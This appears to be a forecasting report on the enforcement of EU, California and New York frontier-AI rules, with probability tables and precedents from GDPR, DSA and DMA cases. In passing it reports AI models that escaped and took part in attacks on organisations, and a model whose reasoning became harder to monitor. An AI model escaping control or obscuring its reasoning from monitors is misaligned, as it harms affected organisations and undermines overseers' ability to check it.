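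Widespread noncompliance makes relief more likely, because lawmakers have little reason to postpone a deadline that nearly everyone can meet. It also slows enforcement when the regulator has limited staff. Otherwise, the number of violators seems to predict the outcome less well than who must fix the problem and whether the regulator can find violations. A forecaster who knew only that 95% of companies had missed a deadline could not have predicted whether the outcome would resemble that of the GDPR or the New York law.

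### Why the pattern is weaker than it looks

The three explanations come from much the same cases that seem to support them, so they were likely to fit well. The table has ten rows and seven features, and some entries rest on debatable judgments. For example, if the year without fines for model providers counts as an extension, the summaries become a case where lawmakers gave extra time to companies that could have complied.

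The cases are also a biased sample, because researchers and journalists write about laws that went wrong and rarely study deadlines that companies met. The lists of postponed EU laws are biased too, since Squire Patton Boggs follows laws that the EU is revising or might revise. Even among the laws it follows, the EU has not so far postponed its ban on products made with forced labour or its ecodesign rules. Deadlines probably hold more often than these cases suggest.

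Some cases may be too young to classify. In early November 2025, more than two years after the DSA's first duties began, the Commission had not issued any fines under it, and the law could have looked like a case of neglect. SB 53 is less than half as old as the DSA was then. New York's hiring law is a safer example of neglect, because it is now older than the DSA was when the Commission fined X.

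These features also tend to occur together. The DSA, the car limits and the training-data summaries all involved few companies, one central enforcer and violations that the enforcer could find. It is hard to tell which feature mattered most, because no older case combined few companies with violations that outsiders could not see. California's law has that combination, since most of what developers must report under it is confidential.

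## Forecasts for the enforcement of frontier AI rules

The forecasts below for frontier developers date from early December 2026. They are based on how long each step took in the older cases and how often one step led to the next. Every probability in this section is this reference's own estimate unless the sentence names another source. The probabilities are rough, so a figure of 30% means that anything from 20% to 40% would be reasonable.

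| Event | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission opens formal proceedings against a general-purpose model provider | 30 June 2027 | 90% |
| The Commission fines such a provider for the first time | 31 December 2027 | 5% |
| The same | 31 December 2028 | 30% |
| The Commission makes a provider's commitments binding | 31 December 2028 | 40% |
| The EU again moves the start of the rules for listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | 35% |
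| A national authority publishes a fine for breaking the high-risk rules | 31 December 2028 | 20% |
| A developer pays or owes a penalty under SB 53 | 31 December 2028 | 20% |
| A developer pays or owes a penalty under the RAISE Act | 31 December 2028 | 10% |

An EU fine counts from the day the Commission announces it, even if the company appeals. A state penalty counts only if a settlement or court order imposes it under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so a judgment against OpenAI under California's older laws would not count.

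### The AI Office's staff and budget

The AI Office grew much more slowly than the Commission had planned. In May 2024 the Commission announced that the office would start work that June with more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained in an opinion piece that about half a year later it had some 85, of whom around 30 worked on the AI Act. The office had more than 125 staff in autumn 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, and more than 140 by spring 2026. Over 40 of those worked in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

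It is less clear how many people can investigate a frontier developer. At the end of July 2026, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Three days later, McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all of them had joined the existing unit, it would have doubled. But Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cited a late September figure from the New York Times that still put the safety unit at about 40 people. Either the two earlier figures describe much the same team, or the new staff had not yet arrived.

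The best available figure for the EU AI Office's funding is €46.5 million, reported by Transformer in autumn 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has no law to enforce, began with £100 million. The AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, hired only EU citizens and took months to fill each post. At least two of its staff left for the British institute that year. Some of the hiring since then is also for other work. According to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, the 53 posts planned in late 2025 were for centralising enforcement and running a regulatory sandbox, where companies test AI systems under supervision.

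If a serious case occupies ten people for two years, a unit of 40 could have four cases open at once and finish two a year. The figure of ten people is a guess, but the result fits the DSA record, where a different Commission team has imposed three fines and accepted four sets of commitments in three years.

### Formal proceedings by mid-2027

In the three platform cases that ended in fines, the Commission opened proceedings two to four months after its first request for information. OpenAI and Anthropic received their requests in August or October 2026, so at the same pace proceedings would open between October 2026 and February 2027. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources expect them to open in December or January.

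Requests alone would justify a much lower forecast, because the Commission sent 76 requests under the DSA and opened only 16 sets of proceedings. But the AI cases have gone further, because the Commission has asked both companies follow-up questions and officials have evidently discussed dates with people outside the Commission.

Leaked dates often slip, so the chance that proceedings open by the end of January is only about 60%. Officials had meant to decide the X case before the summer of 2025 but did not do so until that December. A delay of the same length from January would end in June 2027, still within the forecast period. Proceedings against Google, or against a company that has published no training-data summary, would count too. The remaining 10% covers the chance that the Commission settles for informal promises, accepts that the research exemption protects both companies, or holds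 back because of trade talks.

### The first EU fine

The table shows when the first fine would arrive if the Commission opened proceedings in January 2027 and worked at the pace of earlier cases.

| Earlier case | From proceedings to fine | Equivalent date for an AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Apple and Meta, under the DMA | 13 months | February 2028 |
| Temu, under the DSA | 19 months | August 2028 |
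| X, under the DSA | 24 months | January 2029 |
| AliExpress, under the DSA, and Google, under the DMA | 28 months | May 2029 |

A fine by the end of 2027 would require a case to finish in eleven months or less, faster than any of these. The 5% chance mostly reflects the possibility of a simpler violation, such as a company refusing to answer a request for information.

A forecast of fines by the end of 2028 should draw on all past proceedings, because most have not ended in fines. The Commission opened eight sets of DSA proceedings in 2023 and 2024, and only the one against Temu led to a fine within 23 months. Under the DMA, it began investigating three companies in March 2024 and fined two of them within 23 months. The AI Act's duties to assess and reduce risk are much more like the DSA's than the DMA's, so the estimated chance that a proceeding leads to a fine should stay close to one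 in eight.

Two facts raise the probability a little. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents themselves, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that the models escaped, and it has few other developers to distract it. Other facts lower the probability. Both companies can afford all the lawyers they need, and the Commission took 17 months to go from preliminary findings to a fine against X, which it knew would go to court. Trade pressure delayed that fine by seven months at most, but even a four-month delay would push a case on Temu's timetable from August to December 2028.

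The chance of a fine by the end of 2028 is about 30%. Once proceedings are open, whichever of the two cases goes better has about a 20% chance of producing a fine by then. The other case adds only about 5 points, since the same legal argument could defeat both. Multiplying the combined 25% by the 90% chance of proceedings gives a little over 22%. Other violations add about 8 points, chiefly a missing training-data summary, an unfiled incident report or a misleading answer to a request. The chance passes 50% only around the end of 2029.

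Binding commitments are more likely than a fine. Three of the eight early proceedings under the EU's Digital Services Act led to binding commitments within two years, including the TikTok Lite case, which took three and a half months. A developer that wants to release its next model in Europe has good reason to offer such commitments.

### How large the fine might be

The AI Act's 3% ceiling on fines comes to €300 million for every €10 billion of a company's turnover. The alternative ceiling of €15 million applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

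The Commission and national regulators have rarely fined large companies close to the legal maximum. Apple's €500 million fine under the DMA was less than 0.2% of its turnover, against a maximum of 10%. Meta's record GDPR fine was about 1% of its turnover, against a maximum of 4%. X's €120 million fine was closer to the maximum because X earns far less than Apple or Meta. The first company fined under the AI Act will almost certainly ask for a reduction like the one AliExpress received because DSA enforcement was still new.

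If a large developer is the first to be fined, the fine will most likely be between 0.2% and 1% of its turnover. For a company with €30 billion in turnover, that is €60 million to €300 million, compared with a maximum of €900 million. The central estimate for the first fine is €150 million, with an 80% range of €10 million to €600 million. The range extends down to €10 million because the first fine could go to a small provider for a missing summary. There is about a 10% chance that the first fine will exceed half the maximum for the company fined.

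On the forecasting platform Metaculus, a page by skmmcj (2025) showed a higher median forecast, €2.62 billion, but for the largest GDPR fine before 2031. Only five people had contributed to the forecast. It is also no guide to the first fine under a new law, because it concerns the largest of thousands of fines under a law that allows higher fines.

### A second extension for high-risk AI

Lawmakers have postponed five EU laws besides the AI Act in the recent round of simplification, three of them more than once. That suggests a 60% chance of a second extension for the AI Act, but this is too high because some of those second delays took longer to come than the AI Act has left.

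The first AI extension took eight months from proposal to law. At that speed, the Commission would have to propose another by about April 2027 for it to pass in time. But lawmakers passed the 2023 extension for medical devices in under ten weeks, so a proposal as late as September could still succeed.

The conditions that justified the first extension have improved only slightly. One technical standard has been published, and the rest are still in development. The Commission took comments on its draft guidelines for classifying high-risk systems until 23 June 2026 (Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*). According to Uuk, it is collecting comments on the template for rights impact assessments until 15 January 2027. Employers and others who must fill in that template will have to send the results to their national authority, but many countries may have nobody to receive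 them.

Business pressure also continues. The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an October letter to EU heads of government from 59 entrepreneurs, scientists and other leaders, puts "Simplification over Suffocation" first among its five priorities. But the summer's hacking incidents have made it harder for lawmakers to vote to delay any AI law, even though CV-sorting software had nothing to do with them. Lawmakers might also cut particular duties and leave the date alone, as they did with staff literacy. The 35% estimate for the date itself allows for that.

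### Penalties in California and New York

California's consumer privacy law is a useful precedent for SB 53 because the attorney general enforces both. The attorney general could enforce the privacy law from July 2020 and announced the first penalty, $1.2 million from the cosmetics chain Sephora, in August 2022. A similar two-year gap would put the first SB 53 penalty in early 2028. But the privacy law covers thousands of companies and SB 53 only a handful, so the attorney general will have fewer violations to pursue.

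The estimate for SB 53 has three parts:

- The attorney general finds a violation that the state could prove by the end of 2027 (60%). His office is already investigating OpenAI, although most of what developers report under the law is confidential.
- He relies on SB 53 as well as the older laws (50%), which already allow court orders and potentially much larger penalties.
- The case ends in a settlement or judgment by the end of 2028 (65%). A developer would probably rather pay a few million dollars than argue over its safety framework in public.

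Multiplied together, these give just under 20%.

The RAISE Act starts a year later than California's law, and New York has no case against OpenAI to which it could add a claim. But violations of the act's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and its registration requirement would be easy to prove, since an official need only compare two dates. These factors partly offset each other, and half the California figure seems about right.

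Congress could still cancel both laws. That has become less likely since the Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The estimates assume a 10% chance that Congress or a court blocks one of the laws before the end of 2028.

### Frontier developers and ordinary users of AI

The capacity model's forecasts differ greatly between the two groups that the AI Act regulates. Marcelin notes researchers' concern that splitting enforcement between the Commission and national authorities will make it uneven.

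Universal violation can last only if the number of companies exceeds KF/c, where K is the number of cases finished each year, F is the typical fine and c is the cost of complying. Suppose there are a dozen frontier developers, two finished cases a year and a typical fine of €150 million. If a duty costs €10 million a year, such as writing risk assessments and reporting incidents, the threshold is 30 companies. Twelve developers are too few to spread the risk of a fine that thinly, so each is better off complying. If complying means holding back a profitable model at a cost of €100 million, the threshold falls to three companies, and all twelve could rationally violate the duty.

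This suggests that frontier developers will soon meet most of their paperwork duties, but that fines alone won't make them delay a release. Only the Commission's power to restrict or recall a model could do that.

Suppose a country has 5,000 employers, lenders and hospitals using high-risk AI. Its authority finishes 20 cases a year with an average fine of €0.7 million, the GDPR average excluding the ten largest fines, and compliance costs €50,000 per firm. Once more than 280 firms, or just under 6%, are in violation, ignoring the rules is cheaper than complying. Firms are unlikely to begin with 94% compliance, so this group will probably settle into widespread violation, with occasional cases that start from a complaint.

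The first national fine could nevertheless come quickly. Austria issued its first GDPR fine within five months, and only one keen authority among the 27 countries is needed. But many of these authorities are new, and the 13 months between December 2027 and the end of 2028 leave little time. The rules have a 65% chance of starting on schedule, and if they do, a published fine by the end of 2028 is about 30% likely. Multiplying these probabilities gives the 20% in the first table.

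### What others expect

The closest published forecast comes from Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money. In May 2026, Manifold's *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action* gave a 63% chance of a formal enforcement action against a frontier lab during the year. A formal request for information counts if the authority announces it publicly. The AI Office sent such requests in August and Virkkunen confirmed them, so the answer seems to be yes. The market's 63% is lower than this report's 90% for a harder event because the traders were forecasting before the incidents and before the Commission had enforcement powers.

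Advisers to companies expect selective enforcement. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), from a Czech business site, predicts that enforcement will at first depend on complaints. It expects systematic checks to become realistic in three to five years, once the EU team reaches 80 people, half the number that eight think tanks have asked for. This is reasonable for frontier developers, but the site is written for Czech firms that use AI in healthcare and hiring, and for them the size of the Czech authority matters much more than the size of the Brussels team.

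Lawyers have focused on what the AI Office is allowed to do. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls its powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI, including independent evaluations with access to source code. Mätzler takes the first requests as a sign that the office expects providers to have spent the past year drafting their documents and appointing a representative. Lawyers who sell compliance advice benefit from this interpretation. Similar advisers predicted stricter enforcement in New York City after the Comptroller's audit, but that has not happened yet.

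Politicians closer to the work are more pessimistic. Voss told a POLITICO podcast that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk. The New York Times article that Uuk summarises found that limits on staff and money had already hampered enforcement. The estimates here are closer to the critics' views on fines and to the lawyers' views on formal proceedings, because opening a case takes far less work than finishing one.

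### Why enforcement could be harsher than the record

The platform cases concerned harms that had built up over years, whereas the AI cases began with attacks on named organisations. More incidents are likely. If one hit a European bank or hospital, the Commission would be under great pressure to use its power to restrict a model, and threatening to do so might be enough, as it was with TikTok Lite.

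The Commission also has better sources than it had in its early DSA cases. It can interview company staff and has opened a confidential whistleblower channel, according to McNeil. Mätzler adds that firms building on a provider's model have their own reporting channel, and that the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser, a post still vacant in autumn 2025. California's investigators have also collected answers from OpenAI. If the company told the Commission something different, the Commission could fine it for a misleading answer without settling whether the Act covers tests.

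Political support has grown as well. In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing frontier models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, reports that the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament signed a letter asking the Commission to use its powers in full. A reader convinced by all this could reasonably put the chance of a fine by the end of 2028 at about 50%.

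### Why it could be weaker

The first cases depend on a disputed reading of the research exemption. A cautious legal service might advise the Commission to open proceedings, accept commitments and close the case before any court could rule on that reading.

Even where the law clearly applies, violations may be hard to prove because developers largely set their own standards. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives two examples from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. OpenAI also reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released it anyway because it regarded the model's alignment as the main safeguard. Martino Lena thinks such choices may be defensible. To fine a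 company over one, the Commission would have to show that the choice was unreasonable, and there is no agreed standard to judge it by.

Political support for enforcement could also weaken. As of late September, von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to tighten regulation, given what it might cost Europe if other countries did not follow, according to the New York Times. McNeil notes that recent EU fines on American companies had annoyed President Trump, who still has influence over tariffs despite his party's defeat in Congress. On this view, the chance of a fine by the end of 2028 is about 15%. The table's 30% forecast gives this view somewhat more weight than the view that enforcement will be harsher, mainly because every large EU case so far has taken longer than its supporters hoped.

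### What should change the estimates

| Observation | Forecast affected | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic open by 31 January 2027 | EU fine by end of 2028 | 30% to 35% |
| No proceedings by that date | EU fine by end of 2028 | 30% to 22% |
| Preliminary findings by 30 September 2027 | EU fine by end of 2028 | to 60% |
| No preliminary findings by 31 March 2028 | EU fine by end of 2028 | to 10% |
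| A new escape harms an organisation in the EU | Binding commitments by end of 2028 | 40% to 55% |
| EU judges accept that the Commission cannot reach companies without a presence in Europe | EU fine by end of 2028 | 30% to 15% |
| The US opens a trade investigation that covers the AI Act | EU fine by end of 2028 | 30% to 25% |
| The safety unit grows to 80 people by the end of 2027 | EU fine by end of 2028 | 30% to 35% |
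| Standards bodies publish most of the missing standards by 30 June 2027 | Second high-risk extension | 35% to 15% |
| Most standards are still missing on that date | Second high-risk extension | 35% to 50% |
| The Commission proposes a new date | Second high-risk extension | to 85% |
| California adds SB 53 to its case against OpenAI | SB 53 penalty by end of 2028 | 20% to 45% |
| The Ninth Circuit applies strict scrutiny in the xAI case | SB 53 and RAISE Act penalties | 20% to 12%, and 10% to 6% |

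Preliminary findings matter most because they start the last stage of a case. In the platform cases, fines came 10 to 17 months after these findings. At that pace, findings in September 2027 would lead to a fine between July 2028 and February 2029. If findings came after March 2028, a fine that year would have to come faster than in any of those cases.

The changes to the estimate cannot be added together. A new escape, for example, would also make proceedings, commitments and extra staff more likely, so raising the estimate separately for each would count the same event several times.
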